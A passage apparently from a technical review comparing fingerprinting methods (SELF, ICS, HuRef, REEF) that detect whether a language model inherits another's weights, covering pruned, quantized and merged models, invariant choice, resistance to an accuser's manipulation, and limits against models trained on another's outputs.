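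ICS is unaffected by reordering, but it misses four of these five models. SELF detects all five, though it only barely detects the pruned one. SELF detects quantized and merged models more easily. Its distances are at most 0.02 for quantized copies of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and about 2 between a merged model and its three sources.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the results depend heavily on the choice of invariant. They measured the gap between the closest unrelated pair of models and the most distant related pair. The gap was 11.3 using the first eight layers but −10.3 using the last eight, so some unrelated models were closer to each other than some related ones. Replacing the query-key products with value-output products gave −8.1. All these versions are invariant under the same kinds of transformation, so choosing between them required experiments. The early layers probably work better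 because fine-tuning changes them less than the late ones.

A fingerprint should also be hard to abuse, because an accuser may cheat. Zhang and colleagues searched for input tokens that make two unrelated models look alike, and raised one of HuRef's similarity measures between Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%. REEF's score for Llama2-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B varied from 0.20 to 0.68 depending on the dataset. An accuser can't choose favorable inputs for a fingerprint that uses only weights.

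But such fingerprints detect only inherited weights, so a large distance does not rule out that one model learned from another's outputs. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama2-7B's weights and also learned from the outputs of OpenLlama2-7B and MPT-7B. SELF measured a distance of 0.4 to Llama2-7B but 56 and 45 to the other two. SELF also missed a model that contains a very small share of TinyLlama's weights, as did the other methods tested on it.
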